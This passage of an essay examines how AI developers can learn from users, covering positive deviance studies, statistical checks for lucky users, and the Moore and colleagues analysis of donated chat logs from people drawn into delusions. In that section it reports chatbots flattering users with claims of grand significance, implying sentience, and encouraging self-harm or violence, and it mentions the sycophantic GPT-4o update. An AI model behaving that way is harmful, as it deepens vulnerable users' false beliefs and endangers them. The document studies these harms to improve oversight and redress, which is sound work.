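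A developer that finds young users over-represented could run a survey instead of arguing about the value of *b*. It could ask 5,000 randomly chosen users under 25 and 5,000 users of all ages whether they had experienced the problem. If the true shares were 1.67% and 1%, it should find about 83 cases in the younger group and 50 in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The survey would still miss harm that people hadn't noticed, and some users wouldn't answer. But it would reach people who never file reports, and the developer would know from the reports which group to ask about.

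## Finding and spreading good practices that few users have discovered

Developers learn about failures from complaints, but people who do well with an AI product rarely tell anyone. Users also seldom praise an answer in the conversation, and a message such as "Perfect, thanks" doesn't show how the user got a good answer. The user may not even know that other people use the product differently.

Averages hide rare successes as well. Suppose people succeed at 60% of the tasks they bring to a chatbot, but one user in 10,000 has found a way of working that succeeds 90% of the time. These users add only 0.003 percentage points to the average success rate. Grouping conversations by topic probably wouldn't reveal them either, because these users ask about the same things as everyone else.

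Positive deviance is a method for finding the few people who have discovered a good practice and learning from them. It became known through work on child nutrition in poor communities, and hospitals later adopted it.

### Child nutrition in Vietnam

Marsh, Schroeder and colleagues (2004), in *The power of positive deviance*, describe positive deviants as people who do something uncommon and get better results than neighbours facing similar risks. Their method has six steps:

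1. The community and its partners define a good outcome, such as a healthy weight for a child in a poor family.
2. They find four to six people who have achieved it despite high risk.
3. They interview and observe these people to learn what they do differently.
4. They check that the behaviour is uncommon and that the people who need it could adopt it.
5. They design activities that help others take it up.
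6. They monitor the programme and evaluate the results.

In Vietnamese villages where many children were malnourished, some poor families had thriving children. Their mothers added tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies to the cooking pot (Bradley, Curry and colleagues, 2009, *Research in action*). Other families could collect the same food but generally thought it unsuitable for young children.

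Marsh and colleagues report that severe malnutrition fell by 74% among children under three who took part in the programmes. Later authors report this result less carefully. Bradley and colleagues give a 75% fall in childhood malnutrition, omitting "severe", and *Leveraging the Positive Deviance Approach to Drive Behavior Change in Noncommunicable Diseases* gives 85%. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that the early studies were too weak to show that the programmes caused the improvement.

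Save the Children, the charity behind the work, therefore ran a randomised trial in 12 communes. *An integrated child nutrition intervention improved growth of younger, more malnourished children* (2002), the trial's report, found no statistically significant difference in growth overall, although Marsh and colleagues write that children in the programme "grew better". A benefit appeared only among children aged 15 months or younger who were already malnourished at the start. Over four months, their weight-for-age score fell by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for similar children outside the programme. The researchers suggest that the overall result may have been weak because fewer children than expected were malnourished at the start, or because the comparison children received deworming treatment.

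The trial did find other benefits. According to Marsh and colleagues, children in the programme ate more often and had fewer respiratory infections, and some improvements reached children who hadn't attended the group sessions. Mothers seem to have passed the practices on to each other. Results from other countries also include better growth. *Effectiveness of Positive Deviance Approach to Reduce Malnutrition among under Five Children* cites a 12.8% fall in the prevalence of underweight children in Cambodia relative to a control group.

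### Faster treatment for heart attacks

In the Vietnamese version of the method, people start copying a practice before anyone has tested it on a large scale. Bradley and colleagues added a step that tests the practice statistically before it spreads. They applied the method to "door-to-balloon time", the time between a heart attack patient's arrival at hospital and the procedure that reopens the blocked artery. US guidelines set a target of 90 minutes, but in 2004 and 2005 fewer than half of patients received treatment that quickly.

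The researchers used a national registry to find about 35 hospitals whose median treatment time over their last 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. They visited the most improved hospitals first and stopped after 11, when visits no longer produced new ideas. They interviewed 122 staff, turned the ideas into a survey of 365 randomly selected hospitals, and compared each hospital's answers with its treatment times.

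| Practice | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|
| Emergency doctors call in the treatment team without waiting for a cardiologist | 8 minutes |
| Staff get immediate feedback on their times | 9 minutes |
| One phone call alerts the whole team | 14 minutes |
| The team prepares while the patient is still in the ambulance, using a heart tracing made on the way | 15 minutes |
| The hospital expects the team to arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of a call | 16 minutes |

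About 1,000 of the 1,400 US hospitals that perform the procedure then joined a campaign to adopt such practices. By 2008, about 75% of patients received treatment within 90 minutes. We can't credit the campaign with all of the improvement, because the government had begun publishing hospitals' results and offering modest financial incentives around the same time. Hospitals in the campaign did better than the others, but they had volunteered for it and might have done better anyway.

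Faster treatment didn't clearly save more lives. According to *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013), from the American College of Cardiology, which had helped to run the campaign, a study of 96,738 patients found that the median time to treatment fell from 83 to 67 minutes in three years, while the death rate in hospital hardly changed, going from 4.8% to 4.7%.

Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015) offered an explanation in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*. Hospitals were performing the procedure on 55% more patients than before, and the risk of death in this changing group was rising for other reasons. For an individual patient, each 10-minute reduction in treatment time was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital. The researchers, who included Bradley, adjusted for differences between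 patients but did not randomly assign them to faster or slower treatment. Their result makes it plausible that the campaign helped, but an official who looked only at treatment times would have missed the rising risk of death.

*What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* (Baxter, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 37 articles about 22 projects. Most of the projects identified successful people or hospitals and suggested reasons for their success, but they rarely tested or spread the practices, and few used comparison groups. *Implementing behavior change in healthcare epidemiology and antimicrobial stewardship* describes a later review of 14 infection control studies. Eight of them reported better hand hygiene, but all 14 were observational or quasi-experimental. Positive deviance is good at producing ideas, but there is much less evidence that copying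 them works.

### Lead users

Companies looking for new product ideas can study lead users, a term von Hippel (1986) introduced in *Lead Users* for people whose strong needs today will become common in a market months or years later. Lead users often try to meet these needs themselves, so von Hippel argues that companies can learn from their designs as well as their requests. Typical users are less help with unfamiliar products. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) cites experiments in which people who had recently used an object in a familiar way found it harder to think of a new use for it.

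Urban and von Hippel (1986) tested the idea with software for designing circuit boards. They identified lead users and developed a product concept from what they learned from them. A representative sample of users strongly preferred this concept to the alternatives, so the needs of unusual users can be a good guide to what others will want. But people can prefer a product concept without working any better with the actual product.

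*A Next Generation Assets-Based Public Health Intervention Development Model* treats positive deviance and lead-user research as related methods because both are ways to find solutions that people have found for themselves. The main difference is whether other people could use the solution now. A tenant who gets correct legal advice from a chatbot because she always tells it which city she lives in is a positive deviant, and any other tenant could copy her today. An adviser at a housing charity who handles 50 cases a day might write a program that checks the deadlines the chatbot gives against a database of local laws. The adviser is a lead user. Most tenants couldn't run the program, but the chatbot's developer could build in the same check.

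### Looking for good practices among AI users

To apply positive deviance to an AI product, a developer first needs an outcome that someone can check. For the tenants, this could be whether the deadline they were given matches local law, and for programmers, whether the code passes tests the AI hasn't seen. Ratings are a poor choice because users may rate an answer highly for flattering them.

The developer then has to find people who achieve this outcome repeatedly with ordinary resources. A tenant may do better because they have a law degree, pay for a stronger model or ask easier questions, rather than because they have a practice that others could copy.

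Marsh and colleagues say the method typically suits behaviour that 1% to 10% of people already practise, because rarer examples are expensive to find. A practice used by one person in 10,000 is a hundred times rarer than the bottom of that range. Searching logs costs an AI company much less than visiting villages costs a charity, but only if the logs show who succeeded.

#### Interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. After human researchers review its interview plan, it talks to each person for 10 to 15 minutes and then helps analyse the transcripts. The first test covered 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, recruited through sites for paid online tasks.

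Interviewees described some practices that others could try. A music producer asked chatbots for long lists of word pairings and tried them over an instrumental until one led to a hook. A data quality manager used AI as a tutor to keep learning, and compared this to studying a language with a teacher instead of relying on a translation app.

Anthropic wanted to test the tool and learn how people felt about AI, and it didn't choose people for their results. The interviews therefore don't show whether the music producer writes better songs than colleagues who work differently. Bradley and colleagues, by contrast, measured hospitals' performance before deciding whom to interview.

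People may also hide how they use AI. In the general workforce group, 69% mentioned social stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process". A company that asks its staff to nominate the best AI users could therefore miss some of them. It might find them through confidential interviews, if it doesn't pass their names to a manager.

A practice used by one person in 10,000 has about a 12% chance of appearing among 1,250 randomly chosen people. For its next round, held over one week in December, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, according to *What 81,000 people*. A random sample of that size would include about eight people who use the practice. But the interviews were about hopes, concerns and experiences with AI, so those eight might not have mentioned it.

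#### Logs

Logs help because people don't always describe their own habits accurately. In the first round of interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic points out that the two groups contained different people and that users may rework an answer after the conversation ends, so the gap doesn't prove that people misjudge themselves.

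A log study could compare people who succeed with people who fail at the same task. Bean and colleagues' medical experiment made this possible because the researchers knew the correct answers for each scenario. The participant who seems to have held back a detail to check the chatbot's suggestions may have found a good practice, but one example isn't enough to tell whether it caused a better decision.

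Ordinary logs rarely include the right answer. A developer could start with tasks that leave a visible result, such as code that passes its tests, and compare users with similar experience who used the same version of the model. For housing advice, the developer would have to pay someone who knows the law to check a sample of answers.

#### Shared prompts and workflows

People also publish prompts and workflows that have worked for them. These are easy to collect and copy, but people usually share a prompt after it has done something impressive and seldom report the times it didn't help. The number of people who copy a prompt measures how appealing it looks. A developer should treat a popular prompt the way Bradley and colleagues treated ideas from their hospital visits, as something to test on other people.

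A shared prompt may also leave out the most important part of a practice. The housing adviser could publish her exact prompt, but readers wouldn't know which answers she rejects.

### Lucky users

Some people who appear to be positive deviants have only been lucky. Suppose 1,000 equally able users each try 20 tasks, with a 60% chance of success on each one. The probability that a particular user succeeds on at least 18 is

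190 × 0.6¹⁸ × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6¹⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.0036

Three or four of the 1,000 users should therefore succeed on at least 18 tasks by luck. An interviewer would probably find something unusual about each of them, such as saying good morning at the start of every conversation or writing in capital letters. The users might believe that these habits explain their success.

The simplest check is to give the same people 20 new tasks. Users who were only lucky should average 12 successes, like everyone else, while users whose practice gives them a 90% chance of success should average 18.

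The table shows the results of applying this check to a million users, 100 of whom have such a practice. After each round of 20 new tasks, the developer keeps only the users who succeeded on at least 18.

| Stage | Users with the practice | Other users | Share with the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After 20 tasks | 68 | 3,611 | 2% |
| After 20 fresh tasks | 46 | 13 | 78% |
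| After another 20 | 31 | Almost certainly none | Nearly 100% |

If the developer interviewed the best users after the first round, 98% of them would have nothing to teach, but after the second round most would have the practice. The check drops more than half of the people who have the practice, which matters little if the aim is to find it, since a few dozen people are enough to learn from.

The tasks have to be new. The developer chose these people for their results on the original 20, so studying those in more detail can't remove the luck. Bradley and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring good times across 50 cases and then testing their ideas in a separate, much larger set of hospitals.

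Testing users on new tasks shows whether their success came from luck or lasting ability, but not what causes that ability. An excellent programmer who always says good morning to the chatbot will do well on every set of tasks, whether or not the greeting helps. To find out, the developer has to ask other people to try the greeting.

In a randomised trial, the developer could take 200 ordinary users, teach the practice to a random half of them and give everyone 20 new tasks. The untrained group should succeed on about 1,200 of its 2,000 tasks. If the practice raises the chance of success to 70%, the trained group should succeed on about 1,400. If the practice has no effect, a gap of more than about 60 would occur by chance in only one in 20 such trials. Users differ in ability, so a real trial would need more people, but random assignment would spread the talented ones across both groups.

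Without an untrained group, the developer can easily mistake a change in luck for an effect of training. Six or seven of the original 1,000 users should succeed on six tasks or fewer through bad luck. If the developer taught those six or seven to say good morning and tested them again, they would average about 12 successes, and the greeting would seem to have at least doubled their success rate.

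### Testing a way of working on other people

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work for Microsoft and studied its assistant, Copilot. They tested methods that trainers and researchers had designed, not habits copied from Gap's most successful AI users, but the experiment is still useful evidence about what happens when an organisation gives people a new way of working with AI.

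In the first task, 194 pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

| | Free to choose | Required method |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a document | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
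| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

Pairs using the required method scored lower than the others, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A language model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the pairs using the required method all worked in the afternoon and the others worked in the morning. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness could explain the whole gap only if its effect were about three times larger than published research has found.

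Of the 165 participants in the afternoon group who answered questions about the method, 77 couldn't meet their partner by video and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. A practice that requires two people to get a video call working within half an hour may suit the team that invented it but fail elsewhere. The pairs who followed the instructions still scored lower on average than those who could choose, although the groups in this comparison were no longer randomly assigned.

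In the second task, training encouraged the afternoon group to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the morning group learned Copilot's basic features. Everyone then wrote a document alone. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More people with the partnership training got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose this measure after seeing that most scores were at the top of the scale. More than half of the afternoon group submitted nothing.

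These results don't show whether copying a practice from successful coworkers would help. To test that, Farach and colleagues would have had to find employees who repeatedly wrote better plans with Copilot, work out what they did, and teach it to a random half of the others in the same session.

Simulations can narrow down what to test first. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) used simulated workers to compare two ways of using AI agents. The "outcome-max" approach produced more verified work per token (a small piece of text that a model processes) but lowered quality on some hard tasks. The paper notes that real people still need to try it before conclusions can be drawn about workplaces.

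### Practices that stop working

Some practices work only for experts. A doctor can test a chatbot's diagnosis by withholding a symptom and then revealing it, because she knows how it should change the diagnosis. A patient who copies her may leave out the detail that would have led the chatbot to recommend an ambulance. A trial should therefore include the people meant to adopt the practice, and should report results for beginners and experts separately.

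AI can widen or narrow the gap between more and less skilled workers even when no one teaches them new practices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a sales trial in which a chatbot handled the first part of each call and left the harder cases to 40 human agents. This favoured the more skilled agents. In another trial, AI assistance made novices perform more like the best workers. When a good practice is hard to teach, building it into the product may help beginners more than publishing advice.

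Other practices stop helping when the model changes. Suppose the tenant's habit of naming her city raises the share of correct deadlines from 60% to 70%. The developer then updates the chatbot so that it always asks where the user lives, and everyone gets correct deadlines 75% of the time. People who still name their city have gone from 70% to 75% and may recommend the habit more strongly, although it no longer makes a difference. The developer can discover this only by repeating the comparison with people who don't name their city. Anyone who publishes such advice should say which model they tested and when.

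The most misleading practices make people happier without improving their results. For example, telling a chatbot to be encouraging may make work more pleasant but leave the same errors. In the first round of Anthropic's interviews, 86% of the general workforce group said AI saved them time, but that figure is based on their own impressions. A mathematician in the same project said that checking the AI's work took about as much time as the AI had saved.

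People may also fail to notice when a method makes their work worse. At Gap Inc., pairs who had to use the method rated their experience 3.5 out of 5, and pairs who worked freely rated theirs 3.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These ratings alone would have given the company no reason to drop the method.

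## Users as people harmed and users as witnesses

It takes successful users a few minutes to describe how they work, but people harmed by a chatbot may have to go back over the worst months of their lives for the benefit of the company that made it. One view is that the developer should protect and compensate these users without asking for anything in return. Another is that they know things nobody else does, and that ignoring them would wrong them again.

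### The case for protection and the case for listening

A tenant paid €180 for a repair after a chatbot gave her the wrong legal deadline. On the first view, the developer owes her a correction and perhaps her money, even if her report contains nothing new. The developer should also find the cause, since it has the engineers, the logs and the revenue. If she has to repeat her question in five new chats before anyone takes her seriously, she is doing unpaid testing for the developer.

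*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls on organisations to recognise that helping to design AI systems is work, and warns that some forms of community involvement may be exploitative. It also warns against "participation-washing", in which involving people makes a project look fairer than it is. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives a precedent from the 1970s and 1980s, when large US companies widely adopted participatory design for office technology. Consumers got better products, but participants didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

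The second view draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes "testimonial injustice", in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. A support team would do this if it dismissed an accurate report because its author has a psychiatric diagnosis. Fricker also describes "hermeneutical injustice", in which people struggle to understand or explain an experience because people like them have had little say in the concepts their society uses. If only a developer's staff choose the categories on a report form, users whose experience fits none of them may be unable to report it.

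Dai and colleagues add a political argument. Many proposals for "democratic AI" would consult the public before a model is released about what rules it should follow, much as voters choose who should govern in an election. But a democratic government also needs continuing consent, which citizens can withdraw. Dai and colleagues conclude that the public needs a way to raise problems together after an AI system is released, and that these complaints must be able to influence what happens next.

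The comparison with government is imperfect. Most people can stop using a chatbot more easily than they can leave a country, and even a company that reads every complaint still makes all the decisions. The argument is stronger for people who can't opt out, such as a patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe or a woman whose husband talks to a chatbot all night.

### When the person harmed doesn't complain

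Users drawn into delusions by a chatbot are the hardest case for both views. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that don't change when the person meets conflicting evidence. Someone in this state may reject protection and, as a witness, insist that the conversations are going wonderfully. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had visibly adopted false beliefs.

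When a chatbot harms a user, a partner or relative may be the first to notice. Dai and colleagues imagine someone reporting that a chatbot has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one". Around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions". Many of the crises had been going on for weeks, so the update couldn't fully explain them.

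OpenAI withdrew the update within days but took no comparably quick public action on the delusions. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was more complex and a rollback wouldn't have fixed it. They also speculate that Reddit threads and magazine features emphasise individual stories, which are less convincing evidence of a systematic fault than many similar posts on Twitter.

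Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation for people harmed in this way, in 2025 while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown (Patriquin, *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*). People sent their stories through an online form, and some joined a group chat. Futurism reported more than 50 submissions when the chat had just over two dozen active members. By January 2026 the support group had about 200 members, including friends and relatives of people affected (Michigan Public, 2026).

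Allan Brooks, one of the group's moderators, says in Futurism's *Reality Check* that the group aims to be a safety net for people dealing with the consequences and to help those still caught up in a delusion. It doesn't claim to provide therapy. Members say it has kept several people from having a breakdown, which is encouraging, but there is no comparison with people who didn't join.

### Nineteen donated chat histories

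The project also helped researchers obtain conversations that normally only the user and the company can see. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some people, including relatives, responded to a survey the researchers advertised. Others gave their logs to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details before sharing the logs with the researchers. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories.

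The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to it, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match.

| What the researchers looked for | Result |
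|---|---|
| Delusional thinking by the user | 15.5% of users' messages |
| Claims that the user or their ideas had grand significance | 37.5% of the chatbots' messages |
| Claims or hints that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% of the chatbots' messages |
| Responses to 69 messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm | Discouraged self-harm or suggested help in 56.4% of cases, encouraged or enabled it in 9.9% |
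| Responses to 82 messages with violent thoughts | Discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases, encouraged it in 33.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the last figure as 17%, probably through a mix-up with the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

Nine of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether AI is sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

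Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The chatbots' affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already attached may also have talked longer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are only correlations.

The individual percentages are also less reliable than they look. In a check of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, but for claims about what the chatbot could do, agreement was barely above chance. Two researchers read every message Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. A company that called the police after every violent flag would have made 51 mistaken calls.

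Still, the logs provide evidence unavailable from memory. One participant concluded that the chatbot might have lied, then wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". Someone looking back months later might not mention that they had forgiven the chatbot.

### The risks of using donated logs

The sample contains only people who had recognised the harm, or whose relatives had. It therefore mostly misses people who still believe the chatbot and people who have nobody to notice the harm. The researchers also excluded logs that weren't in English or showed no sign of delusions. All 19 logs therefore contained delusions, and the study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users.

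Hindsight creates a second problem, because the researchers knew that these conversations had ended badly when they decided which behaviours to code. They also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much without harm. A behaviour that appears in these logs, such as telling users their ideas are historic, may therefore be just as common in conversations that did no harm.

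Even a behaviour that is much more common in delusional conversations can be a poor warning sign. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations involve a user who is becoming delusional. If the chatbot claims to be conscious in 80% of those and in 5% of the rest, a search for such claims will find 800 delusional conversations and about 50,000 others, so fewer than 2% of the results will be delusional conversations. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to their participants and shouldn't be used to classify conversations as delusional.

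Consent is difficult because people can agree to share a log while unwell and regret it later. A relative may have access to the log but no right to share it, and the log may contain other people's secrets. The research team had ethics approval, removed identifying details before analysis and decided not to release the full logs. These steps protect donors from strangers, but family and friends may still recognise a story that has also appeared in the press.

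Donating a log can also be distressing. A person has to sign back in to the product to export the history, and reading it may bring back shame or even the belief. Donors shouldn't have to search their logs for private details or mark the worst passages. The Human Line Project removes identifiers for donors, which spares them some of that work.

Donated logs can outlast the models that produced them. Most of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' study were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 test cases, and found that current chatbots still showed behaviours associated with these spirals. However, the new model continues a conversation in which an older one has already encouraged the user, so the test doesn't show whether the new model would have started the spiral.

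### A complaint system in which companies have to answer

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints on to the companies concerned and treats harmed consumers mainly as people who deserve an answer. A company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs more time.

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025. The agency sent about 5.98 million of them to companies, which answered 99.6% on time. Millions of people can therefore get an answer, at least when companies have to provide it.

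But companies closed 53% of the complaints with only an explanation. Another 37% led to help other than money, such as a corrected record, and fewer than 1% led to a payment. Payments were rare mostly because 88% of the complaints concerned credit reporting, where people usually want a correction. Companies paid money in 12% of credit card complaints and 10% of bank account complaints.

The CFPB's account casts doubt on Dai and colleagues' view that patterns in these complaints have not led to enforcement. In December 2022 the agency ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over failings that affected more than 16 million accounts. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Fact Sheet Enforcement under Director Chopra Rolling Updates* (2025) lists the case among the agency's key actions. In its announcement, the CFPB thanked people who had complained about the bank and said their complaints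 "aided in the detection of some of the illegal activity".

This shows that complaints contributed to a major enforcement action, but not that a pattern in the database started it. Staff may have read the complaints after opening the investigation, or learned more from a few detailed ones than from the total. CFPB's *Four million complaints* says more generally that complaints help the agency decide where to focus supervision and enforcement. *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, likewise says complaints help the agency choose between enforcement, supervision, regulation and education.

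Dai and colleagues' claim is more defensible in a narrower form. None of these accounts describes a rule that requires the CFPB to act when complaints follow a certain pattern, so the system still lacks the third part of an AIR mechanism.

The Wells Fargo case also shows why pooled evidence matters to the people harmed. The order included more than $2 billion for customers, including people who had never complained. That is about 19 times the roughly $105 million that companies reported paying in response to individual complaints in 2025, a figure the CFPB hasn't verified.

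But enforcement depends on who runs the agency. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) counts 47 enforcement cases that the agency has dismissed or ended under its current leadership, and only one new case. The count comes from an advocacy group, but others can check it because the legal actions are public. The CFPB still searches complaints for patterns when its leaders want it to. Its performance report for fiscal 2025 describes a review of complaints for evidence of "debanking", the closing or refusal of accounts for improper reasons, after a presidential order made that a priority.

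The handling of individual complaints proved more durable, though politics still affected it. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) describes a stop-work order in 2025 and a reported backlog of 16,000 complaints, but companies still answered millions of complaints that year. For this reason, an AI complaint system could require companies to reply whether or not a regulator takes an interest in the case.

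### Whom to believe

Under the protection view, a developer should help people without first making them prove their case, while under the witness view it should take their accounts seriously, which also means checking them. The two views conflict less if staff separate what the chatbot wrote, what the user believed and what happened afterwards.

Suppose someone writes to an AI company to say that he and its chatbot have invented faster-than-light travel. He is wrong about physics, but his letter is good evidence that the chatbot may have encouraged a delusion. Two participants in Moore and colleagues' study felt they needed to share their discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. A company that deletes such letters as nonsense loses this evidence and overlooks a person who may need help.

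If staff refused to check what the chatbot told him because he seems unwell, that would be testimonial injustice. They can doubt the invention without doing him that injustice, because there are good reasons to doubt it whoever wrote the letter. With his permission, staff can confirm from the log what the chatbot said, and a relative or doctor may know what happened outside the conversation.

Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Moore and colleagues' team included a psychiatrist, but the researchers wrote the codes and did all the human checking themselves. They recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment to users. Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would probably disagree, and a sample of only harmed people doesn't represent them. Before turning such findings into rules, a developer should ask both the donors and people who value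 these relationships to comment.

Support groups can help people find words for what happened to them, which addresses the problem Fricker describes. They can also make accounts less independent, because members may start describing different experiences in the same terms. Chat logs from before someone joined a group don't have this influence, so researchers should rely on them for what the chatbot did and on interviews for the consequences.

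### Who does the work

A developer that studies its logs without asking harmed users anything spares them all effort but gives them no say in how it uses their conversations or what it concludes. *Power to the People?* notes that this kind of passive participation, in which people contribute data just by using a service, has increasingly been linked to privacy violations and surveillance.

A short first report is a better compromise. The tenant could write two sentences and attach a link to her chat, and the developer's staff would then look up the law and repeat her question. She could add more, but she would be entitled to an answer even if she didn't.

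The CFPB says bad actors use language models and AI agents to flood it with duplicate and false complaints, making it harder to help real people and to use the data. In February 2026 it added warnings telling people to take credit-report errors to the credit bureau first, and began requiring everyone who complains to agree to statements about their eligibility. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump-Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes steps to reduce the number* (2026) quotes consumer groups who call the notices intimidating and say they will hide real problems.

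False reports can ruin a database, but much of the evidence for fraud comes from the companies named in the complaints. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. An AI company would have the same incentive to call inconvenient reports fake. An independent body could check a random sample of reports, which would put less pressure on honest people than a warning shown to everyone.

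### Consent and payment

Help should come before any request for data. A person who says they are in danger needs to reach a human, and asking them about research at that moment could make help seem conditional on saying yes. Moore and colleagues found that many participants had repeated crises while talking to chatbots, which suggests that showing a hotline number isn't enough for everyone. They propose that crisis responders could review flagged chats and step in directly. That could save lives, but strangers would read private conversations, often because of a false alarm.

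The developer or an independent group can ask for the log once the person is safe. It should ask for separate consent to investigate the fault, share the log with researchers, publish quotations and train a model, since someone may want the fault fixed without wanting a future chatbot to be trained on their breakdown. People also need a way to change their minds. Asking later will produce fewer logs and over-represent people who recovered, but asking sooner means collecting logs from people who may not be able to choose freely.

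Relatives need a different arrangement. The CFPB accepts complaints from representatives. In one of its examples, a son or daughter settling their dead father's estate had tried more than 14 times to resolve a problem, and the company called within days of the complaint. But in 2025 companies returned 63,200 complaints because an unauthorised third party was involved. Returning such complaints makes sense for a bank account, where an impostor might be after money or information.

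An AI company could accept information from relatives without disclosing any about the user. A wife could report that her husband has stopped sleeping and believes the chatbot has chosen him for a mission, without having to supply his chat logs. The company could offer her advice and look for similar reports, but it shouldn't tell her what he wrote or close his account just because she asks. Otherwise a controlling partner could use the channel to spy on someone. Staff should also count relatives' reports separately, so that one crisis reported by a husband, his wife and his sister isn't counted as three.

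If participation is work, the case for paying people who give interviews or prepare logs is strong. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that turn out to describe a real problem. This could discourage invented reports, but it would also reward people who are good at documenting faults and leave out those too ill to do so. Paying a modest amount for people's time, whatever they report, avoids that bias, although it may attract people who have nothing to report and pressure those who need the money to take part.

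Payment for time should also be separate from compensation for harm. If the tenant gets €30 for an interview, the developer hasn't repaid any of her €180. The developer also shouldn't make compensation depend on an interview, because she would then have to work for money she may already be owed.

### Redress and an answer to every reporter

Some harms are simple to redress. The developer can refund the tenant, correct the chatbot's answer and tell her it has done so. It is much harder to make up for a lost job, a broken marriage or a death. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations include delusions and suicides. A lawsuit can bring compensation and force a company to disclose evidence, but it is slow and requires the plaintiff to prove what caused the harm.

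Answering everyone who reports a problem is a more modest form of redress that also improves the evidence. The developer would say what it had found, whether it had changed anything and, if not, why. The person could then correct a misunderstanding or say that the problem had returned. Once the administrator has dealt with a problem, Dai and colleagues suggest contacting the people who noticed it. The consumer-finance system shows that individual answers are feasible on a large scale, although a company could meet its deadline by sending a polite letter without changing anything.

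For people with delusions, it also matters who sends the answer. Three participants in Moore and colleagues' study felt that someone was watching them, and one believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs. A message from the company about their private conversations could make such beliefs worse. A clinician or support group could deliver the answer instead, if the person agreed.

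This requires organisations that last. The Human Line Project was self-funded and had hired Brooks as its first employee when The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reported on it. Brisson thought he could fund it for another year and a half with money from his earlier businesses. AI companies could pay for such groups through an independent fund, so that the groups wouldn't risk losing their funding by telling the press or a regulator what their members had experienced.

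## From user evidence to a change in the product

Someone with control of the product has to act on user reports before anything changes. The developer's staff first sort the reports, grouping those that may share a cause and picking out the urgent ones. They then try to reproduce the problem, find its cause, choose a fix, check that it worked and tell the people who reported the problem.

This might take an afternoon in the case of the tenant who got the wrong legal deadline, but it is much harder when many people say only that a product has got worse. Anthropic published detailed accounts of two such cases, in September 2025 and April 2026.

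### Claude in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that staff couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation, which found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

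| Fault | What users could notice | Known reach | Start and repair |
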